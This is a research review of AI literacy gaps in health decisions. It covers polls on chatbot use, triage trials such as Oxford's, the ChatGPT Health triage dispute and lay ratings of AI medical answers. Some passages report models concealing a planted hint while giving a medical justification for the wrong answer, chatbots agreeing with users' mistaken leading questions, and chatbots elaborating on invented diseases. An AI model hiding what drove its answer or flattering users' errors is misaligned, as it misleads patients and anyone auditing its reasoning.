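# Evidence of literacy gaps in AI-assisted healthcare decisions by patients and clinicians

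## What it means to lack AI literacy in a health decision

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill a person needs to use an AI system, judge its output and know when not to rely on it. It now matters in ordinary medical care because patients ask chatbots whether a pain can wait until Monday, doctors consult AI about diagnoses, and some software renews prescriptions or helps insurers decide what to pay for. People can be harmed when they misread the output of these systems. But a confusing product, a wrong answer or a rule that nobody can appeal can also harm someone who understands the technology well, so a bad outcome is not by itself evidence that the user lacked AI literacy.

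Health literacy, an older idea than AI literacy, is the ability to find, understand, judge and use health information. A person can have either without the other. For example, a software engineer may know that a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language, can state a falsehood as fluently as a truth. The engineer asks ChatGPT about a blood test, and it replies that the potassium level is harmless. Knowing that the reply might be wrong does not help much if the engineer doesn't know which potassium levels are dangerous.

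The reverse case may have turned up on House086, China's largest online forum for lymphoma patients and their caregivers. A frightened patient had put medical reports through a chatbot and got back an alarming interpretation. Other members read screenshots of the same reports, reassured the patient and offered practical suggestions. Only one reply briefly raised the possibility that the chatbot had misread them, as He (2026), in *Catch the Patient, Not the AI*, recounts. These members could plainly read a lymphoma report. How well they understood the chatbot is harder to say, since they may have thought its mistake too obvious to mention, or the patient's fear more urgent. Across 337 forum records He found that members often answered the medical or emotional question and passed over the AI, although those who did discuss it were more often cautious than approving. About one in six of the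 people who brought AI into a thread felt overwhelmed by its output. (An LLM did the first coding of the threads and He alone checked it, so the counts are rough.)

A person has an AI literacy gap when they understand less about an AI system than their decision requires, and how much it requires varies. Someone who asks a chatbot what "benign" means needs to know very little about chatbots, but someone who asks whether chest pain can wait needs to know much more, including that the answer is based only on the symptoms they thought to type in.

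### Understanding a decision and controlling it

A person understands an AI-assisted decision if they know what the system did and how it can fail, and controls it if they can change or stop it. People often confuse understanding with control, but the two need different remedies. For example, teaching can improve a patient's understanding but cannot give them a right of appeal.

Patients who get advice from a chatbot still make their own decisions. They can close the window, ask again or call a doctor, so when things go wrong, the cause is usually poor understanding.

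When an AI tool advises a clinician, the clinician still makes the decision, and the patient may never learn that AI was involved. OpenEvidence, for example, answers doctors' questions, drawing on the full text of the JAMA medical journals. The company estimates that 40% of US doctors use it daily, a figure repeated in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026).

Patients and clinicians can both lose control of decisions when AI agents or insurers' software are involved. An AI agent carries out steps itself, such as renewing a prescription, as well as giving advice. Insurers' software can help decide whether a claim is paid before the patient knows it is in question. A patient might understand such a system perfectly and still be unable to change the result. A doctor who must sign off on its work may be little better off, with only nominal control, which is the formal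 power to approve or stop a decision without the time, information or skill to use it.

### How many patients and clinicians use AI

About a third of American adults have used a chatbot for health reasons. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. It found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and a quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and got a similar figure, 32%, for use in the past year. In a larger poll in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before.

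Most of this use is probably low-risk. The worrying use is deciding whether to get care at all, and polls find similar rates of it. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 15% of adults use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor, and 16% told KFF that they had done so in the past year. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a late 2025 Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in which 14% of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million people. That looks high, because they also found that a quarter of adults have ever used AI for health, and 14% of that quarter would be nearer 9 million. In the UK, King's Health Partners (2026) found that 15% of the public had used a chatbot instead of contacting a family doctor or another National Health Service provider.

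Many symptoms clear up without a doctor, and in those cases a chatbot that said so would have spared the patient an unnecessary visit. None of these polls established what was wrong with the people who stayed home, so they don't show whether skipping the visit harmed them.

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that 72% use at least one AI tool in their practice. The AMA's news article by O'Reilly gives the share who use AI as 81%, but that figure covers "awareness or use" and includes another 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The most common task was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, while only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The survey also found that 27% had received no training from any source,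 and only 11% of those with some training had received "a lot".

British family doctors (GPs) report less use. The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) and the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, surveyed more than 2,100 GPs in 2025. According to RCGP's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*, 28% used AI, and 11% used only tools they had found themselves, such as ChatGPT. No employer had vetted these tools for them.

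Patients cannot report a system they never saw, so polls like these cannot count the people whose care or insurance claims pass through agents and insurer software. People also misjudge less hidden uses. UK adults in the King's survey estimated on average that 39% of GPs used AI in clinical decisions, but the actual figure was 8%, according to Research Live's *Seventh of the public using AI for health advice*. In a US survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, about half of adults said they knew little or nothing about how AI is used to create and share health information.

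### Comparing the person, the AI and the two together

Researchers can test whether people decide better or worse with AI, which counting users does not show. They take a set of cases with known right answers, often vignettes (written descriptions that stand in for real patients), and collect three scores. One score comes from people working without AI, one from the AI alone, and one from a separate group of people working with the AI.

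Suppose people alone get 60 cases in 100 right, the AI alone gets 90, and people using the AI get 62. The AI's answers could have raised the score by 30 but raised it by only 2, so nearly all the potential benefit was lost between the AI's answers and the final decisions. If the AI alone had also scored 60, the same 62 would not show such a loss, because there would have been little benefit to lose. An Oxford trial of chatbots with members of the public, discussed in the next section, made a similar comparison.

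Researchers usually measure the "AI alone" score by giving the AI the whole vignette, clearly written and with the important details included. A worried person at home may leave out half of those details. Some of the gap between 90 and 62 may therefore come from information the AI never received, rather than from the user's trust in its answers.

To measure trust directly, researchers need to sort cases by whether the AI was right and whether the user followed it. Over-reliance is following AI output when it is wrong, and its rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the user followed. Under-reliance is rejecting AI output when it is right, and its rate is the share of the AI's right answers that the user rejected.

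Here is an invented set of 100 cases that would produce the score of 62:

| | User follows the AI | User rejects the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 60 (ends right) | 30 (ends wrong) | 90 |
| AI is wrong | 8 (ends wrong) | 2 (ends right) | 10 |

The table assumes that users who reject a right answer always make an error, and that users who reject a wrong answer always correct it. Both assumptions are true by definition for a yes-or-no question, such as whether to go to hospital tonight. The second can fail when there are many possible diagnoses, because a user can reject one wrong diagnosis and settle on another.

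The over-reliance rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The under-reliance rate is 30 out of 90, or 33%. This user trusted the AI too much and too little over the same 100 cases, and the lower of the two rates did more damage to the score: under-reliance accounts for 30 of the 38 errors, simply because the AI was right so much more often than it was wrong. (The count ignores severity. If the eight wrong answers the user followed all missed heart attacks, they could easily matter more than the other thirty errors.)

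A general warning to be careful with AI can therefore backfire. Suppose the user now rejects all 10 wrong answers but, being warier, follows only 45 of the right ones. The user no longer over-relies on the AI, but ends with 55 right, down from 62.

This user lacks calibration, which is how well a person's trust in an answer matches the chance that it is right. They followed 67% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so they trusted the AI more when it was wrong. Someone who followed the AI in 68 randomly chosen cases would, on average, end with about 64 right decisions overall, slightly more than this user reached by judging each answer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, can explain why the user followed so many wrong answers, but not why they rejected thirty right ones.

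Surveys measure how confident people are in their judgement of AI health information but not how accurate that judgement is, so they capture only half of calibration. In its May poll, KFF found that 56% of adults felt confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. The figure was 69% among monthly users and 51% among people who use AI for health occasionally or never. The poll did not test anyone's judgement, so it cannot show whether practice made regular users better judges or confident people simply use chatbots more. People also act on AI health information without strongly trusting it. Only 4% of the recent users described by Raynes and Maese strongly trusted its accuracy, but 14% had skipped a visit because of it.

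### Four explanations for the same harm

When a person makes a bad decision with an AI system, there are at least four places to look for the cause:

- The user did not know enough about the system. If so, a better-informed person using the same system should do better, and training should help.
- The system's design got in the way, for example by burying the urgent advice or never asking about an important symptom. Changing the design should then help the same users, with the same model underneath.
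- The model was wrong. In that case the AI alone should fail on the same cases.
- The rules gave the user no say. A fully informed person would then have met the same fate.

Researchers can use the three scores to identify the model's own errors fairly well. The scores are much less useful for separating the user's ignorance from poor design, because either can lead to a bad decision after a good AI answer. To separate them, researchers have to vary one and hold the other constant, by training only some users or by giving similar users two versions of the product. Rules that leave people no say hardly show up in vignette studies, since participants are normally free to choose any answer, so evidence about those rules has to come from real cases.

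Each of the eight wrong answers in the table required both a faulty model and a user who accepted its output. Whether accepting it was a failure of AI literacy depends on what the user could have noticed. It probably was if the output contradicted a leaflet the user had in hand. If nothing on the screen or in the user's knowledge could have revealed the error, it is hard to see what AI literacy would have added beyond general suspicion, which has the drawback already described.

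Survey answers can be just as ambiguous. King's Health Partners found that 20% of people who had sought health advice from AI said it did not encourage them to get a professional opinion. This could be a design fault, or they could have asked about something that didn't need a professional, such as sunscreen.

Among people who had used AI for health, 19% told KFF that the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for doing so. The figure was 32% among those with household incomes under $40,000. A patient in that position may understand how a chatbot can fail and still use it because they cannot afford a doctor.

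## Patients describing symptoms to a chatbot

Among people who use AI for health information, 41% told KFF that a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, according to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of the advice that chatbots give patients. That decision is a form of triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care and where. Doctors and nurses triage by asking questions, but a patient using a chatbot has to choose which symptoms to mention and then work out what to do about the reply.

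### The Oxford trial

The most detailed evidence on how well people describe symptoms to a chatbot comes from a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults online and gave each of them up to two vignettes from a set of ten. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each vignette addressed the participant as the patient and mixed the symptoms with details of lifestyle and medical history, some of them irrelevant. The participant then chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind the choice.

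Three doctors wrote the vignettes and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named any condition on that list.

Participants in three of the groups consulted an LLM, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 answers. Bean and colleagues also gave the full vignettes directly to the models to see how well they did alone.

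| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

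On their own, the models named a relevant condition from the doctors' list in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group, who had no chatbot, as among chatbot users. Odds here are the chance of naming a relevant condition divided by the chance of not naming one, so the control group still named one in fewer than half of their answers.

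Chatbots made no detectable difference to how well people chose between types of care, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. About 43% of answers were right overall, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. Every group tended to judge cases as less urgent than they were (under-triage). In a public summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues write that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment", but the results support this only for naming conditions.

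The choice of care probably matters more to a patient than the name of the illness, since someone who goes to hospital without suspecting gallstones can still have them diagnosed there. The models were also weakest at choosing care, getting it right in only 56.3% of cases on average even with the complete vignette. Participants who entered the full vignette and followed the reply would therefore have scored only about 13 points higher than participants actually did. With Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users could be due to chance. The often-quoted fall from 95% to 34% therefore exaggerates how much benefit users lost when deciding where to seek care.

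### How the right answer got lost

When given the full text, the models could identify a relevant condition in 95 of 100 cases. In conversations with users, the chatbots mentioned one in about 69% of cases on average, so they failed to mention one in roughly 26 of the 95 cases they could have identified. In at least 34 more, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition but the user's final answer did not include one.

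Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each pairing of model and vignette. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, some because the chatbot asked, and the other nine never did. One user with the gallstones vignette did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. One user seems to have held symptoms back on purpose, to check the model's suggestions against them later. Because the sample is small, the true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 70%.

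The larger loss came after the chatbot replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were on the doctors' list. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were on the list. Conditions picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have matched the list nearly as often. The scoring made some of this loss likely. One matching condition was enough for a correct answer and wrong ones were not penalized, so users who narrowed down the chatbot's suggestions risked dropping the only match.

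The models also made mistakes that users did not cause. Twice, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Two other replies focused on a single unimportant term from the user's message, in one case "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model recommended that a participant in the UK call both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line.

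Two people given the subarachnoid haemorrhage vignette sent GPT-4o very similar messages. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues note beside the transcripts that only the second user mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding, so the model had some reason to treat the two messages differently. But both users had described a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can also mean meningitis, so self-care was dangerous advice for either of them. The model could have asked the first user how the headache began.

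### Whether AI literacy explains the result

Before the trial, Bean and colleagues asked participants about their education, English, internet use, medical expertise and experience with LLMs. They tested whether these differences affected the results, but reported the tests only in supplementary tables and do not discuss them in the article. The tests could not show whether AI literacy affected the results, because experience with LLMs is a poor stand-in for it. Someone can use ChatGPT every day to write emails and never learn how it handles a vague description of pain. The trial did not measure AI literacy directly, train some users, or give them a better-designed chatbot.

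In the transcripts, a user who leaves out the location of a pain may not realise that the chatbot has only the message to go on, which would be a gap in AI literacy. Or the user may not know that location helps to distinguish gallstones from indigestion, which would be a gap in health literacy. Doctors don't expect patients to know this, so they ask. Bean and colleagues also compare chatbots with doctors, and conclude that chatbots for patients will need similar interviewing skills. On that view, the chatbot did not elicit the missing details from the nine users who never gave a complete account, and this was a failure of the chatbot whatever those users knew about AI.

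AI literacy looks even less useful for choosing between the conditions a chatbot suggests. To pick the right one out of two or three, a user needs some medical knowledge, or a chatbot that explains clearly which is most likely and which is most dangerous. Knowing that these systems can give different answers to nearly the same message would help, since the user might then rephrase the question and ask again. The person whom GPT-4o advised to lie down in a dark room might have got better advice that way, but nothing in the reply would have prompted a second try.

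In a survey after the task, Bean and colleagues found that participants tended to be more confident when their choice of care was right, so they were not entirely unaware of their mistakes. GPT-4o users were also more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, although GPT-4o had not helped them choose care. Such trust matters most when the answer is wrong, which is a separate problem from describing symptoms.

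The participants were also healthy people who were paid £2.25 to imagine having an illness. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to read past the first line of the reply, so it is hard to say which way this biases the results.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between 21 August and 14 October 2024, and newer models have since replaced the three models they tested. The newer ones would very likely do better when given the full vignettes, but would not necessarily be better at drawing out information that users don't mention. Better performance on the vignettes could matter a good deal for the choice of care, where the old models had a lot of room to improve.

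### Other trials with human users

A German trial in March 2024 gives clearer evidence that results depend on which product people use. Each of 600 adults read one of 27 cases that real patients had described in their own words. They chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checker app, and then chose again. The share of correct choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT, from 54.8% to 54.2%.

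The researchers entered the symptoms themselves and showed participants only the resulting advice, so users leaving out symptoms cannot explain why ChatGPT failed to help. Most of the difference was in minor illnesses. Among cases that people could safely treat at home, Ada raised correct choices from 13.1% to 36.9%, while ChatGPT lowered them from 16.3% to 8.1%. People who changed their minds after reading ChatGPT's advice mostly chose more urgent care. That may have helped in emergencies, where correct choices rose from 68.2% to 90.9%, but there were too few emergencies to be sure.

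Participants were randomly assigned to Ada or ChatGPT, so the two groups should have been about equally AI-literate. The Ada group improved and the ChatGPT group did not, although neither had been taught anything about AI. This is good evidence that a better product can help people without teaching them about AI. It doesn't show what made Ada better, because the two products differ in both how they produce advice and how they present it. Interviews with 24 other people suggest that presentation played some part. Some felt overwhelmed by the number of possible illnesses and chose urgent care because they could not sort through them. One had been fairly sure that a case was not urgent until ChatGPT listed the most serious possibilities first. Others liked Ada's estimates of how many people out of 100 with the same symptoms would have each condition.

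Google researchers tested the design of the conversation more directly in *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their real symptoms, to one of five chatbots. One was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with little added instruction, which left the user to lead the conversation. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, either by working through standard medical questions or choosing their own.

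Breda and colleagues counted a chatbot as correct if its top five diagnoses included the one the user reported receiving from a clinician. The four chatbots that drew out more information were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. How they chose their questions made little difference: the chatbots with standard questions scored 77.5% and those that chose their own scored 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 1,200 users reported a diagnosis, and they may have misremembered it. But the symptoms were real, and random assignment had again spread the more and less AI-literate users across all five chatbots. People will give at least some of the information missing from an ordinary chat if the chatbot asks for it.

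In the Oxford trial, users wrote down a relevant condition at the end in 34.5% of cases, although the chatbots had mentioned one in about two-thirds of conversations or more. Breda and colleagues misread the trial as evidence that lay people's involvement cut the AI's diagnostic accuracy from 94.5% to 34.5%, largely because users gave incomplete information. Better interviewing could have recovered the 26 or so cases in 100 that went wrong before the chatbot could mention a relevant condition. It would not by itself have helped with the larger number in which the user saw a relevant condition and left it out. Breda and colleagues' experiment does not address those cases, because they scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses and not what the user then decided to do.

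*Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a trial under way in Pakistan, compares two versions of GPT-4o. According to its registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, 220 people will work through medical scenarios with either the standard version or one that must ask about the patient's history before suggesting anything. The second version must then set out the possible conditions, how likely each is and what care to seek, in a fixed format. Because both versions use the same model, any difference in results should come from the design. However, the trial changes the questions and the format together, so it may not show which of them helped. It began in July 2026 and should finish in July 2027, when GPT-4o will be even more out of date.

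A larger trial has already finished in China. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 adults, nearly five times as many as the Oxford trial. Each participant read one of 48 vignettes, guessed up to three causes and chose how soon to seek care. They then consulted either the Chinese LLM DeepSeek or an ordinary search engine, and answered again. The researchers also gave the vignettes to four models alone and to 33 experienced doctors. Recording a first guess improves on the Oxford design because it can show when a chatbot leads someone to abandon a correct answer, as well as when it corrects a wrong one.

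The university ran the trial between 27 April and 1 July 2025, according to the registration, but its results appear to be unpublished. The researchers excluded people who finished in under 180 seconds in the search group or under 360 seconds in the DeepSeek group. Someone who took five minutes would therefore be kept in the search group but excluded from the DeepSeek group. This difference may remove more careless users from the DeepSeek group and make the chatbot look more helpful than it was.

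No completed trial appears to have tested the decisions that lay people make with a 2026 model. The closest evidence is a small experiment without human users, reported in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues sent three models, chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, a vague opening message like one a patient might type, then followed it with a script that revealed more serious facts.

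In 9 of the 12 conversations Hua and colleagues ran, the first reply included self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. One script began with vomiting and a guess at food poisoning. All three models suggested home care, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medicines. The patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection. When the researchers added a general instruction to establish the important facts first, early self-care advice disappeared from all 12 conversations, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply.

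### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health is OpenAI's consumer health service within ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested it over three days in January 2026 and found that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. No patients took part, and the researchers entered the vignettes themselves. Each vignette had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether other people had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced barriers to getting care. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

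The 51.6% represents 33 errors in 64 replies, which covered only two illnesses: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that can follow a missed insulin dose). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The patient in that vignette has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and ChatGPT Health often treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

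ChatGPT Health made no errors in 128 replies about four more obvious emergencies (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a torn aorta). Across all six illnesses, it made 33 errors in 192 replies, or 17%. That rate arguably understates the problem, since people may have less need of a chatbot when an emergency is obvious. But the 51.6% error rate for the other two illnesses depends so heavily on one asthma case that it is weak evidence about emergencies in general. *CARE-Bench* repeats the 51.6% as the rate for "clear emergency vignettes", which a reader could easily take to include strokes.

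ChatGPT Health also made many errors in the other direction. In cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues considered safe to watch at home, 64.8% of its replies recommended seeing a doctor. The figure was 95.3% when the message contained only symptoms and history, which is all that most people at home can provide, and 34.4% when it also included measurements and examination findings. However, these cases covered only four illnesses, and two of them were blood in the urine after exercise and bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult. Seeing a doctor about either of those may not be a mistake.

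In a March 2026 reply, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera attributed the triage failures to the researchers' exam-style prompt. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to pick a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and choose an answer even if it would normally ask for more detail. In the reply's test of five other models on 17 vignettes, accuracy was 63.6% with exam-style prompts and 70.1% with messages like those a patient might send.

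The effect of the forced choice was much larger in one asthma case. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 trials when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Two Gemini models changed in the same way, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

This is a serious objection to the original test, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues also report results that weaken it. When they tried the original prompts for asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, including the forced choice, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 trials, although it had failed on their own asthma case in that format. Claude Opus 4.6, which had handled the forced choice before, got only 7 of 16 asthma trials and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis trials right. Removing the exam instructions from the original prompts helped some models and hurt others.

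The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in their region. They used LLMs to write the vignettes and judge the free-text replies. Even with patient-style messages, the tested models gave wrong recommendations about 30% of the time. The exam format probably explains part of the errors in some models, but how much it explains in ChatGPT Health is unknown.

In the original test's borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels of care were both acceptable, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 13.3% of replies when the message mentioned other people playing down the symptoms, and in 3.3% when it did not. Hua and colleagues note in their summary of the test that the shifts were mostly towards less urgent care. Many people would naturally add that their husband thinks it's nothing. Knowing to leave that out, or to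 ask again without it, would be useful AI literacy, but the test could not show whether ordinary users have it.

### Why tests without human users cannot measure a literacy gap

A literacy gap depends partly on what the user understands, which a test without users cannot measure. One of ChatGPT Health's replies about the asthma case recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours but also warned that the patient's condition was "unstable and needs prompt treatment". Someone who read that might go to hospital the same night or wait the full two days. The test counts the reply as an error either way, though only the patient who waits comes to harm.

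Researchers often use an LLM to play the patient instead of recruiting people. Bean and colleagues tested whether this works by rerunning their trial with GPT-4o in place of the human participants. They told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and to assess the symptoms with help from one of the trial's three chatbots. The simulated patients chose the right care in 57.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for human users, and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, compared with less than 34.5%.

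The simulated patients were also far more uniform than people. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and vignette, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. Their results barely predicted which vignettes human users would find difficult. Where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing care, human users scored only about 2 to 3 points higher on average, and the two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

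Models' scores on medical exam questions were also largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same illnesses from MedQA, a widely used test built from medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about an illness while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching vignette right.

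Researchers still use simulated patients. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a November evaluation of triage tools for patients, GPT-5.2 runs one of the tools, plays the patient who talks to it and serves as a judge of the result. Human evaluators also rated the output for 40 vignettes, but rating a conversation is different from deciding what to do about your own chest pain. Researchers can instruct a simulated patient to be vague, forgetful or frightened. To give it realistic misunderstandings about AI, they would first have to learn from real patients what those are.

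## Patients judging whether an answer is safe to follow

A patient who has described their symptoms to a chatbot still has to decide whether to follow its reply. No nurse or pharmacist checks the reply first, so the patient has to notice if it is dangerous.

### Why a wrong answer looks like a right one

People who cannot check medical advice themselves often judge it by how it sounds. In Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*, the Mount Sinai researcher Mahmud Omar explains that an unsure doctor may hesitate, hedge or order another test, but an LLM gives a wrong answer with the same confidence as a right one.

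In a 2025 experiment at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital and medical school, researchers gave chatbots fictional patient cases that each contained one invented disease, symptom or test. The chatbots routinely explained the invented item in detail, according to The Independent's *AI chatbots 'highly vulnerable' to repeating false medical information, experts warn*. When the researchers added one line reminding the chatbot that the information might be inaccurate, errors fell by nearly half. A company could build such a line into its product, which would leave patients with fewer errors to catch.

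Patients may not be able to check an answer by reading the explanation that comes with it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, adding a hint that one of the wrong options was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. Explanations that omitted the hint gave only a medical argument for the wrong answer.

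Patients ask chatbots leading questions, such as "This should work, right?" Medindia's *AI Chatbots May Spread Dangerous Health Misinformation* reports that, in a study of 11,000 real health conversations, such questions tended to make chatbots agree even when the user was mistaken. The user may then mistake this agreement for a second opinion.

Checking the facts in an answer is not always enough, because true statements can be dangerous to act on. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) scored six small models for risky language, such as instructions to stop a treatment or unhedged reassurance. On 50 real patient questions, answers with more factual errors were no more likely to contain risky language. Other AI models did the scoring and often disagreed about what counted as overconfident. Noisy scores can hide a real relationship, so the result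 is weak evidence that factual errors and risky language are unrelated.

### Ratings by laypeople and doctors

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) reports the best-known experiment on whether laypeople can spot bad medical answers. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health platform, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Based on four doctors' judgments of whether each AI answer was accurate, they classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. Three groups of about 100 people each then rated samples of the answers.

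In one group, people did not know whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They imagined that they were the patient and gave these average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5 except in the first row:

| | Doctor's answer | High-accuracy AI answer | Low-accuracy AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
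| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, compared with 95% of the high-accuracy ones. At those rates, someone who read all 150 AI answers and kept only those that seemed valid would reduce the share of low-accuracy answers only from 44% to 42%.

The experiment is weaker evidence of over-reliance than its title suggests. An answer could count as low accuracy if most of the four doctors said "maybe", even if none called it wrong. The doctors also knew an AI had written the answers, which seems to have made them harsher. When six other doctors rated the AI's and the HealthTap doctors' answers without knowing which was which, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been acceptable, and laypeople may have been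 partly right to rate them about as highly as a doctor's.

The doctors' answers also set a low standard for clarity. Several were hurried and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained, in clipped medical terms, that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied in one clear sentence that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". A layperson could easily prefer GPT-3's answer because it is easier to read and sounds suitably cautious.

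Another group guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, as expected by chance, but rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had identified the author correctly, but this task did not measure how well they could judge an answer's safety.

GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is far less accurate than current models. Shekar and colleagues argue that their findings should still apply, because newer models also produce convincing errors. But newer models make fewer errors, so someone who trusts every answer will be harmed less often and will also see fewer mistakes that might teach them to be careful.

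Afolabi and colleagues compared how doctors and laypeople rated answers from newer models. They took 30 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions, and had the same three models answer each one. Five doctors and ten laypeople rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The doctors rated the models clearly differently, giving ChatGPT the highest scores for accuracy and the lowest for potential harm. The laypeople gave all three models similar ratings.

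Ten raters are too few to represent patients in general, and these ten averaged about 25 years old and were mostly women in Europe. The two groups also answered different questions. Doctors rated medical accuracy, while laypeople rated how trustworthy, useful and easy to understand each answer was. The laypeople failed to tell better answers from worse ones, but this does not show that they would have missed a dangerous one, because there were few dramatic errors to catch. The doctors flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings.

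Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the doctors rated them as more accurate and complete. If patients take clarity as a sign of quality, they may prefer the less complete answer. However, laypeople tended to trust Gemini's answers more when the doctors rated them as more accurate, so their impressions were not always misleading.

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) surveyed 546 Chinese patients who had used AI to interpret their own symptoms. Those who thought the AI's explanations were better also scored higher on "calibrated illness appraisal", a measure of whether people feel that AI helped them judge how serious their symptoms were, stay calm and recognise when they needed care.

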